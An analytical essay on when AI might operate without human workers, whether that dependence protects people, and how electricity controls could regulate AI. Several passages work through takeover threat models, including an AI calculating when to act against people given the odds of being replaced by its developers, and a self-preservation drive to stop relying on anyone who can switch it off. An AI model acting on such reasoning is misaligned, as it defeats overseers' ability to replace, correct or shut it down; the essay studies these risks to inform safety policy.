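If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is below 0.4%. Stocks of spare parts would help, because chips that last several years don't need replacing every month. AI systems that put survival ahead of speed could also shorten the chain by making cruder chips. A chip that used ten times as much energy per operation would raise the power for a brain-equivalent from 400 watts to 4 kilowatts, which a few large solar panels per copy could supply. Older designs are easier to make, but they still require pure silicon, precise optics and many chemicals, and no machines have yet made even simple chips from raw materials without people.

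### Two forecasts, decades apart

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

Lee argues mainly from experience with robots. Around 2020 he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later Starship is much larger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects some mixture of repair costs, unreliability and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but he expects the company to take years to replace most ordinary taxis.

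These examples are evidence against assuming that a working prototype will lead directly to widespread use. They apply less well to factories, where the owner controls the surroundings and there are no pedestrians. But much of the AI supply chain is outdoors. Lee mentions people who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl through narrow spaces to connect them.

Cotra tried to narrow the disagreement by asking about a weaker milestone, in which AI runs a society by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, as in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. The workers would need no expertise. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. But he rejected her suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest, because the remaining human tasks would be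 spread across the world and a mine in Chile, for example, would need someone there.

If the work now takes 30 million people, automating 99% of it would still leave 300,000. Getting down to a thousand would require automating 99.997%. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand, which could keep the number far above a thousand.

### Hands or brains

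Both agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Lee blames their bodies as well as their software. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force to hold it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, described the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so there is no good data for training a robot. Others reply that robots can use different senses, much as driverless cars add radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to their cameras.

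Cotra thinks the brain is the larger problem. Binder's examples of people who farm and weld with a simple hook support her, and so does a recent test by the robot company Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids tidied rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. If the bodies were the same, better training alone made the robots six times as successful. However, the figures are the company's own, and a 44% failure rate is too high for maintaining a power station.

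Robots do better at a single task in a fixed place. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment robots from the company Aitu that, for one type of product and cloth, separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 pieces a day would need help about 30 times. Another robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. A robot that failed on average once in 760 tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so one perfect shift doesn't rule out occasional failures. Aitu's general manager says that humanoids are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

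Speed varies just as much. The G2 cut the time for tapping a hole in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. But Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, admits its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. A person also has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

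Robot hands are improving too. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, AgiLink, a spin-off of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands and now offers one with touch sensing over its whole surface, which it calls an industry first. Lee concedes that crude hands might be enough for most jobs if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. His objection is therefore strongest for work on equipment that nobody has redesigned, such as old power lines.

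### Wear and repair

Durability may matter more than dexterity. According to Lee, a human body can work for decades with food and rest, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Skin also heals itself, unlike a motor.

What matters for self-sufficiency is whether robots can repair one another fast enough. If a robot runs for D days between breakdowns, and each repair takes r days of another robot's work, the share of the fleet's work that goes into repairs is

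r / D

If each robot broke down once a week and took a day of robot labour to repair, repairs would take up about a seventh of the fleet's work. If each repair took more than a week of labour, the robots would break down faster than the fleet could repair them. Making spare parts would take further work. Robots that Lee rightly calls uneconomic today could still sustain themselves, as long as repairs were simple and the parts didn't come from a factory that only people could run.

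UBTech says its next humanoid robot, the Walker S3, runs for up to eight hours at a time, swaps its batteries in 30 seconds and takes 76% less time to repair, Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*. The time between breakdowns in ordinary factory use would be more informative than any of these figures.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge isn't in textbooks.

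Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because automating them is profitable, so the knowledge will already be in the systems by the time it matters. Cotra also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it can start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her reply about training is the stronger one, because her forecast includes ten years of automation with the experts still at work, while Lee's example removes them overnight. But that training would take time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tells Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations doing real work. Trial and error in a fab would also be slow. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced production line, so even a brilliant engineer making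 one complete attempt after another would see only about four results a year. Running many experiments in parallel would help, as would simulations and tests of single steps. Lost know-how is therefore most dangerous to an AI that has never worked in the factories it would have to take over.

### Who would pay for the last 1%

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will want to automate the whole chain. Lee asked whether a fab would run much faster without its workers. If not, automation would only save the owner some salaries, a modest gain for such an expensive factory. Collier and Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and new fabs in the United States have struggled to find trained staff. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable but doubted that a lack of physical labour was preventing them, since the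 shortage might be of expertise.

Money is probably not the obstacle to trying. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* says that building fabs costs little compared with what customers already pay for AI hardware, and suggests that Nvidia could pay for entire new generations of fabs.

The motive to replace workers is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that thousands of obscure components go into chips and power plants, and that few companies would train an AI specially to make each one. A $10 million robot that replaced three workers on $50,000 a year would take a very long time to earn back its price. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, because their makers could spread development costs over every job in the economy. Lee thinks a specialised machine with a human helper will usually stay cheaper. If he is right, competition could leave AI still dependent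 on a few workers, and someone would have to pay to replace them for a reason other than profit, such as keeping factories running in a war or an epidemic.

### Doing without robots

Robots and fabs may not be the only way for AI to do without people. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post she suggests that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

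Such machines would avoid most of the supply chain. Something as small as a bacterium can gather its own materials, repair itself and reproduce without a mine or a factory. That doesn't show that anything similar could run an AI model, and nobody has a design for one that could. Lee argues that copying what living bodies do might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can match a bird's efficiency and land on a branch.

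This part of the dispute depends on how quickly a mind far beyond the best scientists could invent new technology, which evidence about robots can't settle. Experiments with living matter take time however clever the experimenter is. But Cotra doesn't think rapid invention is very unlikely, which is one reason her forecast is so much earlier than Lee's.

### How many robots there are

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists two research firms' worldwide counts of 19,100 and over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The head of another industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China, according to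 *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

The research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the estimate for 2025.

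The work the robots do is less impressive. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and says their use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage. Denain and Rivière add that most purchases are for research and marketing, so they consider the fast growth a poor guide to the future. But the average price has fallen from $37,000 to $29,600, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026).

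Production of humanoid robots could grow a lot before parts ran short. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and current world output is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, the assembly plants would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate, not counting suppliers. They assume that people do all this work, so production could grow faster if robots built robots.

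These figures allow a rough check on Cotra's ten years. A robot that worked at 40% of human speed for 160 hours a week would do the work of 1.6 full-time employees, so replacing 30 million people would take about 19 million robots. That is two to four years of production at 5 to 10 million a year. IDC expects only 750,000 in 2030, but if output then doubled every year, the total would pass 19 million during 2034. So the number of robots needed doesn't rule out Cotra's date. But the calculation makes assumptions that Lee doubts, namely that the robots can do every job and seldom break, and that the supply chain buys all of them.

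### What would change their minds

Lee said that he would move his date earlier if the number of humanoids took off, even if they were not very good, and especially if they became cheap and easy to repair. Humanoids have become more numerous and cheaper in 2026, which favours Cotra's view, although some of them greet visitors in theme parks, which isn't the kind of work Lee had in mind. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines still needed human helpers.

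Cotra would push her date for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines of any shape failed to take over more of the chain. She would also like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving. Figure's results and the single-task robots in Chinese factories are evidence against stagnation, but those robots handle towels, cloth and seat-belt parts and do not maintain fabs or power plants.

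Cotra most wants to track how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, which nobody has measured yet. This number would include progress by specialised machines, which robot shipment figures leave out, and would show whether the last 1% of human work was shrinking or growing with output.

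## Whether dependence on human work protects humans

If AI systems would soon stop without human workers, they seem to have a good reason to keep those workers alive. Some people therefore see AI's dependence on people as a safeguard:

1. AI needs people to keep its power on and to replace its chips.
2. A superintelligence would value its own continued operation, at least as a means to its other goals.
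3. It would understand how much it depends on people.
4. It would therefore not destroy them.

Debaters often leave such steps unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used AI models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated. It also found that opposing experts on AI risk rarely disagree about current facts. On extinction, they disagree mainly about forecasts and causes. The dispute over dependence is similar, since it concerns how long AI will need people and what an AI would do about that need.

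### An AI that killed everyone might doom itself

The fullest version of the argument is a blog post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would probably lose too, because without people its power plants would stop and nobody would replace its chips, which the group expects to last five to seven years.

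The post considers four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts replies that it would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. Even robots with perfect hands would not settle the matter, since most people have perfectly good hands and still have to learn a trade.
- It might test those skills first. But people would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own grid than to discover that it was lying about its goals.
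- It might get human experts to work for it until it had learned their jobs. It would then need the cooperation of a great many people, spread across the world.
- It might not care whether it survived. In that case it would also have less reason to seize control in the first place, because both motives come from having long-term goals.

The answer about testing is weaker than it looks, because companies already want to automate chip factories and power plants for profit. If they succeed, they will test the AI's skills themselves, openly and with everyone's approval, so nothing will look suspicious. One reader complained more broadly that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side.

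### What would keep running without people

Data centres and power grids need constant work by electricians, utility crews and technicians (Fortune, 2026). Estimates of how soon they would fail without this work are partly guesswork, because nobody has ever abandoned a whole grid.

The most detailed estimates come from SDStaff Una, an engineer with long experience of power plants, who answered a reader's question about a zombie invasion in the column The Straight Dope. The table combines Una's estimates with figures from other sources discussed below.

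| | Time it might run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, empty coal bunkers |
| Gas plant | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator |
| Hydroelectric dam | Days or weeks, perhaps years | Clogged intakes, worn machinery |
| AI chip | 5 to 7 years, perhaps decades | Wear, heat and dust |
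| Solar panel | About 30 years | Slow deterioration |

The grid would fail before its most durable power plants did. Una expects most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours, and only a few isolated sites to have any after a week. When some plants fail, the sudden imbalance between supply and demand can shut down others. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to stop it. A large area in western New York, still producing nearly 6,000 megawatts, would have gone dark too if operators had not cut it off from the rest of the grid. They later used it to restart the rest.

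When the column was written about twenty years ago, coal supplied half of American electricity. It now supplies much less, but gas has taken over much of its share, and the gas pipelines would lose pressure within days.

Estimates for dams vary the most. The cartoonist Randall Munroe, in an answer reposted as *The last human light* (2021), cites a Hoover Dam operator who told a television programme that the plant would run by itself for several years. Una estimates that most dams would run for only days or weeks. Both could be right, because Hoover Dam may be unusually reliable. But even a dam that could run for years is of little use to a distant data centre once the power lines between them fail.

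Fuel would not usually be the first thing to run out. A nuclear plant can go about 500 days between refuellings, and coal plants typically keep 45 to 60 days' worth of coal on site. Coal supplies about a third of the world's electricity, so if every coal plant held 50 days' worth, those stocks could meet total demand for about 17 days. Data centres use 1.5 to 2.4% of the world's electricity, so with everything else switched off, the same coal could run them for roughly two to three years.

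Coal plants would run short of people to use the coal. Someone has to push it onto conveyors with a bulldozer, and at an average plant someone has to respond to an alarm every one to three hours. AI could probably handle many of those alarms at a plant with modern controls, though Una describes other plants with equipment little changed since the 1950s. The 24-hour estimate therefore applies to a grid that everybody suddenly abandons. An AI that already ran the control rooms could keep parts of the grid going for longer, at least until something needed manual repair.

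Small local grids would do better than large ones. According to National Geographic, a well-designed microgrid with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls could supply reliable power with little human control. Rooftop solar panels last a long time, but many home systems shut off automatically when the main grid goes down. Somebody would have to rewire these systems to use the panels, which would still work.

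### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, cited solar power to challenge the first premise in an online exchange. His critic had argued that without modern industry, an AI's robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months, and the AI would lose electricity within two weeks.

Byrnes asked him to imagine that everyone has died and that one AI, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel. It controls two robots, which collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Byrnes noted that students have built a $20,000 fingerless robot that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. He asked what exactly would break in weeks or months.

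The critic replied that he hadn't realised the AI was assumed to be off the grid. On that assumption, he agreed it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and with difficulty.

Power would not be the main difficulty. A brain-equivalent drawing 400 watts needs about ten square metres of solar panels at a sunny site, plus batteries for the night. Today's largest models don't fit on one chip, but a 12-kilowatt server with eight chips needs only about 300 square metres of panels, the area of a small warehouse roof.

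Chips are a harder problem, because the AI would have to learn to make new ones before the old ones ran out. Byrnes expects well-cooled chips to last for decades and thinks the AI could salvage hundreds of millions of them. Even on less generous assumptions, the supply would last a long time. Suppose it found 100 million usable chips, ran a million at a time and wore each one out in six years:

(100 million / 1 million) × 6 years = 600 years

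A million chips like those in the example server could run almost four million brain-equivalents. Damp and corrosion would ruin many stored chips, so 600 years is far too long, but several decades seems possible.

Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to rebuild industry. Earlier in the exchange, the critic guessed that an AI which had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Byrnes thinks a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which companies have designed to be cheap. For example, machines that draw patterns on a wafer with a beam of electrons are much easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines. They are also very slow, so no company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them. An AI with no competitors and plenty of time might.

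The weak point in Byrnes's scenario is the robots. Building another robot out of scrap is much harder than making coffee under remote control, and no robot can do it today. If the first two broke down before building a third, the AI would be stuck. Byrnes offered the scenario to find out where he and his critic disagreed, and did not claim it was realistic.

However, an AI might be able to try at many sites. If a thousand sites each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But the chances would not be independent, because an AI that lacked a skill at one site would lack it at all of them.

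Byrnes's argument therefore shows that an AI might survive without people before it met the test for self-sufficiency. That weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it, since an AI would want to know its chances of survival before taking the risk.

### Whether an AI would care, and whether it would know

AI Impacts is right that an AI with no long-term goals has less reason to seize power. But an AI could also have goals that span a few years. If it valued each year half as much as the year before, the first six years would make up 98% of everything it cared about, and its chips might last that long. Losing the chip factories would then hardly matter to it, though losing electricity would.

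A patient AI could also risk doing without people if its prospects under human control were bad. Suppose it gives itself a 30% chance of surviving without them. If it sees a 90% chance that they will keep it running until it can manage alone, it does better by waiting. But if it expects its developers to replace it next month and sees only a 5% chance of avoiding that, it does better by acting now. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise argues that an AI facing replacement could have reason to act without being sure its plan would work. It could also act before it was able to make chips, if it expected to learn how before its existing ones failed.

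A superintelligence is more likely than a weaker system to understand that it depends on human work. An AI far more capable than the best humans would almost certainly know where its electricity came from. A less capable one might know this in general but misjudge the details, such as how long a substation runs without maintenance or whether its robots could replace a transformer. The most worrying system in this respect would be one that could do enormous harm but couldn't see that it was also harming itself.

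AI systems may also differ from one another, and a reckless one could destroy the infrastructure that the careful ones depended on. The argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single agent. The careful systems would have a reason to stop the reckless one, but people's safety would depend on whether they could.

The Sociable reports that RAND, an American research organisation, lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to pose a true extinction threat. This requirement makes sense for an AI that has to keep operating for a long time, but dependence on maintainers gives people less protection against a catastrophe that continues after the AI has failed.

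### Protection for a limited time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that an AI would start out using human infrastructure. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it could keep doing so until it had built something better. It wouldn't have to invent a supply chain or industrial machinery from scratch. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and continue until it no longer needed people.

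They add that humans started out naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation, so a superintelligence that began with all of today's industry should find it easier. The comparison supports their claim that a superintelligence could become self-sufficient, but it is little guide to how quickly, since humans took tens of thousands of years. Their conclusion doesn't depend on speed, though. If dependence on human work is the only thing protecting people, it protects them only until a superintelligence becomes self-sufficient, which could take five years or fifty, depending on whose forecast is right.

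*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might want to stop relying on people, because anyone it relies on can switch it off. A deal based only on mutual need would then last only until the AI no longer needed people.

The paper also compares AI's dependence on human work to a predator's dependence on its prey. A predator with nothing else to eat would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction. But the paper says an invasive species may be a better comparison, because developers design AI to do the work that people now do, and native species often dwindle or disappear when a stronger competitor moves into their niche. Even if the predator comparison holds, a predator's need for food protects the prey species but not the individual animals it catches.

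### Survival, freedom and welfare

AI could depend on human work without needing every human. In his debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that a society directed by AI would still need tens of millions of human workers. Suppose it needed 30 million, and each of them needed nine other people to grow food, provide medical care, raise children and so on. AI would then depend on 300 million people, less than 4% of the world's population. This dependence would be a reason to avoid human extinction, but not to protect the other 96%.

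Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if misaligned AIs (ones whose goals conflict with ours) took control, large numbers of people would die, but literal extinction seems unlikely. The author describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Even without extinction, a takeover could be a worse disaster than any in history.

Dependence on human work protects people's freedom even less than their lives. Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But she finds it plausible that they could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

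Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a motive both to keep those people alive and to prevent their escape. An employer who can't run a mine without miners may pay them well or may forbid them to leave. The outcome depends on whether the workers can refuse and what they would lose by refusing.

Lee doubted that workers would put up with taking orders from an AI through earpieces, and said he hoped they wouldn't. If tens of millions of workers stopped together, they could shut down the AI's chip supply. But they would have to coordinate, and many would rely on the AI for wages, food deliveries or medical care. A strike would be harder if it hurt the strikers within days and the AI only after its spare chips ran out.

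Automation would also weaken workers' position well before it replaced them all. If AI needed only a few thousand specialists, it could treat them very well and ignore everyone else. Its dependence on those specialists would give the rest of humanity no bargaining power.

### Electricity as a lever

While people still run the power supply, governments can use AI's need for electricity to regulate it. Anyone can copy a model file in minutes, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, substations, transformers, cooling and usually a grid connection, which are all hard to hide or move. It also needs permits, and officials can attach conditions to them.

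The simplest condition would be to require any company that asks for a very large grid connection to disclose whether it will train advanced models there, who its customers are and how operators could shut the site down in an emergency. Inspectors could check the answers before the power comes on and again whenever the owner adds chips. Grid companies don't have the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous, so another agency would have to do that.

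Existing rules offer precedents, although governments and utilities wrote them for other purposes:

- The European Union requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year.
- Ireland's regulator requires new data centres to provide new generating capacity.
- Singapore decides which companies may build new data centres through a competitive application process.
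- Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, has a special tariff for cryptocurrency mining, under which it can cut a customer's demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

A limit like Hydro-Québec's would slow an AI system down without stopping it. If a one-gigawatt data centre had to cut its demand to 5%, the remaining 50 megawatts could still run 125,000 brain-equivalents at 400 watts each. The limit would also apply for only 300 hours a year, which is less than two weeks. An emergency rule would have to allow a complete shutdown for as long as the emergency lasted, and it would have to cover batteries and backup generators as well as the grid connection.

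Thresholds based on power would also become less useful as chips improved. Today, 500 kilowatts can run about 1,250 brain-equivalents. If each needed only 2 watts, which Epoch considers possible, the same supply could run 250,000. Regulators would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, until it covered so many ordinary buildings that it was of little use. Large training runs would probably remain easier to spot than small groups of chips running finished models.

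Electricity generation is also less concentrated than chip production. Companies can build their own power stations, and a country that imposed strict conditions might lose data centres to one that didn't. Governments could also regulate on-site power stations, because these are large and need fuel and permits, but this would require separate rules. Energy rules therefore work best alongside controls on chips and checks on AI companies, because each can cover some of the others' gaps.

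If hospitals, banks and water companies relied on the AI systems in a data centre, cutting its power would harm their patients and customers. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring owners to separate essential services from experimental AI and to practise shutting down one without the other. They would have to do so early, because ordering a shutdown would become harder as more services came to depend on the data centre.

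Above all, somebody has to be able to carry out an official's order to cut the power. If AI systems ran the control rooms and robots did the repairs, the order would go to the same kind of system it was meant to stop. Keeping control would require manual switches and trained people on site to use them, even after machines could do the job more cheaply.

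## Where human and AI needs overlap and where they conflict

Cutting off a data centre's electricity is difficult partly because hospitals and homes may use the same grid. People and machines both benefit when that grid works, but they also compete for its power, and in a shortage, supplying more to one leaves less for the other.

A need is a condition that a system fails without. Humans and AI would share an interest in maintaining conditions they both need, such as a working grid or a bearable climate, but they would compete for scarce inputs they both need, such as land or copper. A shared interest also protects people less when machines can tolerate conditions that people can't. If machines still run well at temperatures that kill people, their own needs give them little reason to stop the warming in time to protect people.

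| | Humans | Present machines | Possible future machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Pumps, hospitals, heating and cooling | Constant supply | Constant supply, perhaps from their own plants |
| Land | About a third of all land for farming | Sites for data centres, mines and power plants | All of it for solar panels, or none if they move to space |
| Sunlight | Crops and warmth | Solar power | As much as they can collect |
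| Fresh water | A few litres a day to drink, far more to grow food | Cooling and chipmaking | Little, with sealed cooling systems |
| Minerals | Traces in food, plus metals for buildings and tools | Copper, silicon and many rarer elements | Far larger amounts, or more common elements |
| Temperature | A body core near 37 °C | Chips below roughly 100 °C | Perhaps several hundred degrees |
| Air | Oxygen, and few toxins | Clean, dry air, and oxygen for burning fuel | Perhaps none |
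| Stable society | Food supply, medicine, law and peace | Workers, suppliers and peace | Protection from attack and sabotage |

A stable society is the clearest shared need at present. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would hurt both people and AI systems. Self-sufficient machines would still need protection from attack, but they could do without schools, courts and elections.

### Heat

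A person must shed about 100 watts of body heat to keep their core near 37 °C. In hot weather, cooling depends on sweat, so researchers use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It is the lowest temperature that evaporative cooling can reach, and in humid air it is close to the ordinary air temperature.

The climate scientists Sherwood and Huber proposed a survival limit of six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*. Later research found lower limits. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports tests in climate chambers where people's core temperature began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C. Dry heat can kill at even lower wet-bulb temperatures, because people can't sweat fast enough. In the model used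 by *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, older adults in the shade would not survive six hours above 46.4 °C at 10% humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of 21.9 °C. In a simulation from *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, even minimal activity became unsustainable at 50 °C or more, at any humidity.

These limits apply to people without artificial cooling. Air conditioning would keep them alive indoors, but it would use more of the electricity that machines also need.

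Chips shed heat much more easily than people do because they can run hotter than their surroundings. In 35 °C air, a chip at 80 °C is 45 degrees warmer than the air, while human skin is at almost the same temperature. AI chips typically slow down at around 85 to 90 °C, and manufacturers sell car chips that work at up to 125 °C. NASA engineers have run silicon carbide circuits at 500 °C for a year, although those circuits had only a few hundred transistors, compared with more than 100 billion in a leading AI chip.

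A hotter climate would still make cooling more expensive. Suppose the outdoor air is at 47 °C (320 K) and the operator wants to keep a server room at 27 °C (300 K). For each joule of heat removed, the chillers need at least

(320 − 300) / 300 = 0.07 joules of electricity

Real chillers use perhaps three times the minimum, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 200 extra megawatts. Liquid-cooled servers that can run with warmer water would need less. An outdoor temperature that can kill people within hours would therefore raise the data centre's electricity use by at most about a fifth.

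Waste heat would become dangerous to people well before it put the oceans at risk. *Observational and model evidence* cites climate models in which 3 to 4 °C of global warming at times pushes parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia past a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. About 2 PW of new waste heat could cause warming at the low end of that range. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra lists heating and pollution from AI's own industry among the problems a self-sufficient AI population might have to adapt to. Adapting might be easier for machines than stopping the warming, even if people could not adapt.

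### Oxygen, moisture and poisons

People need oxygen, which corrodes many metals, especially in damp or salty air. NACE, an association of corrosion engineers, estimated in 2016 that corrosion costs the world 3.4% of its economic output. Machines would last longer in dry air without oxygen, but some need oxygen to work. Gas turbines burn fuel in it, and the iron-air batteries in Binder's solar farm take it from the air as they discharge.

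Removing the oxygen from the whole atmosphere to prevent rust would take far more effort than protecting machines with paint, sealed cases or rooms full of dry nitrogen. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Using it all up by rusting iron would take about 2.8 million billion tonnes of metal, or about 1,400 years of steel production at a thousand times today's rate.

Poisons are a more realistic source of conflict. Chip factories use arsine, a gas that is dangerous to people at a few parts per million but harmless to finished chips. Factory owners now keep it from leaking because people work inside and live nearby. The owner of an automated factory would have less reason to do so, unless that owner or a government cared about the neighbours.

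### Water and minerals

Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 2.4 MJ of heat. A one-gigawatt data centre cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, enough to supply the homes of 360,000 people at 100 litres each. That is a serious conflict in a dry region, but data centres use little of the water people consume worldwide. The IEA estimated in 2025 that they consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. That is less than 0.02% of what people take from rivers, lakes and wells.

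Using more energy can reduce a data centre's need for natural fresh water. Desalinating seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so supplying that data centre would take 4.5 megawatts, less than half a percent of its power. Sealed cooling systems can avoid most evaporation, though they use more electricity in hot weather. The conflict over fresh water is therefore mainly local, and would not by itself force a superintelligence to deprive people of it.

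Minerals are harder to replace, but people can survive on very little of some of them. For example, Binder's solar power system would use up the world's iodine reserves at about 69 TW. People also need iodine in their diet, but only about 150 micrograms a day each, or roughly 440 tonnes a year for the whole population. A reserve of 6.3 million tonnes would last about 14,000 years at that rate. Machines and people would compete for iodine, but setting aside a tiny fraction of it would meet the human need. A tiny fraction of the copper would not be enough if people want houses, vehicles and power lines as well as survival.

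### Land and sunlight

Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with Binder's solar film would produce

14.9 million km² × 40 W/m² ≈ 600 TW

That is over 30 times the world's present energy supply. Farming uses about a third of all land, mostly for grazing, and crops cover roughly a tenth. Panels could therefore occupy a tenth of the land without displacing any crops, if their builders started with deserts and poor pasture.

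Continued growth would soon use up that room. If the area covered by solar panels doubled every year, it would grow from a tenth of the land to all of it, reaching the 6 PW ceiling, in about three years and four months. Builders might prefer farmland well before they ran out of desert, because long power lines slow the expansion and panels on cropland add less heat to the planet than panels on bright sand.

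In an open market, farmers would have trouble outbidding AIs for land. A hectare of solar film would yield about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $35,000 at one cent each, while a hectare of wheat brings in roughly $900. The comparison leaves out costs on both sides, and electricity might become much cheaper, but with a 40-fold difference in revenue, the estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion.

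Food doesn't have to come from fields, though. The world's eight billion people consume about 0.8 TW of food energy. Companies already make small amounts of protein with bacteria that feed on hydrogen, which electricity can produce from water. If factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into edible calories, feeding everyone would take 8 TW, or solar panels covering an area about the size of Great Britain. Nobody has fed a population this way, and a diet needs more than calories. Still, machines could take most farmland without starving everyone, provided that somebody built the factories first and gave people the food.

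### Disputes over electricity today

People and data centres already compete for electricity where supply can't grow as fast as demand. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day in the year to May 2025 to $270 the next year and $329 the year after. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for the year to May 2026 to existing and expected data centres. That comes to about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

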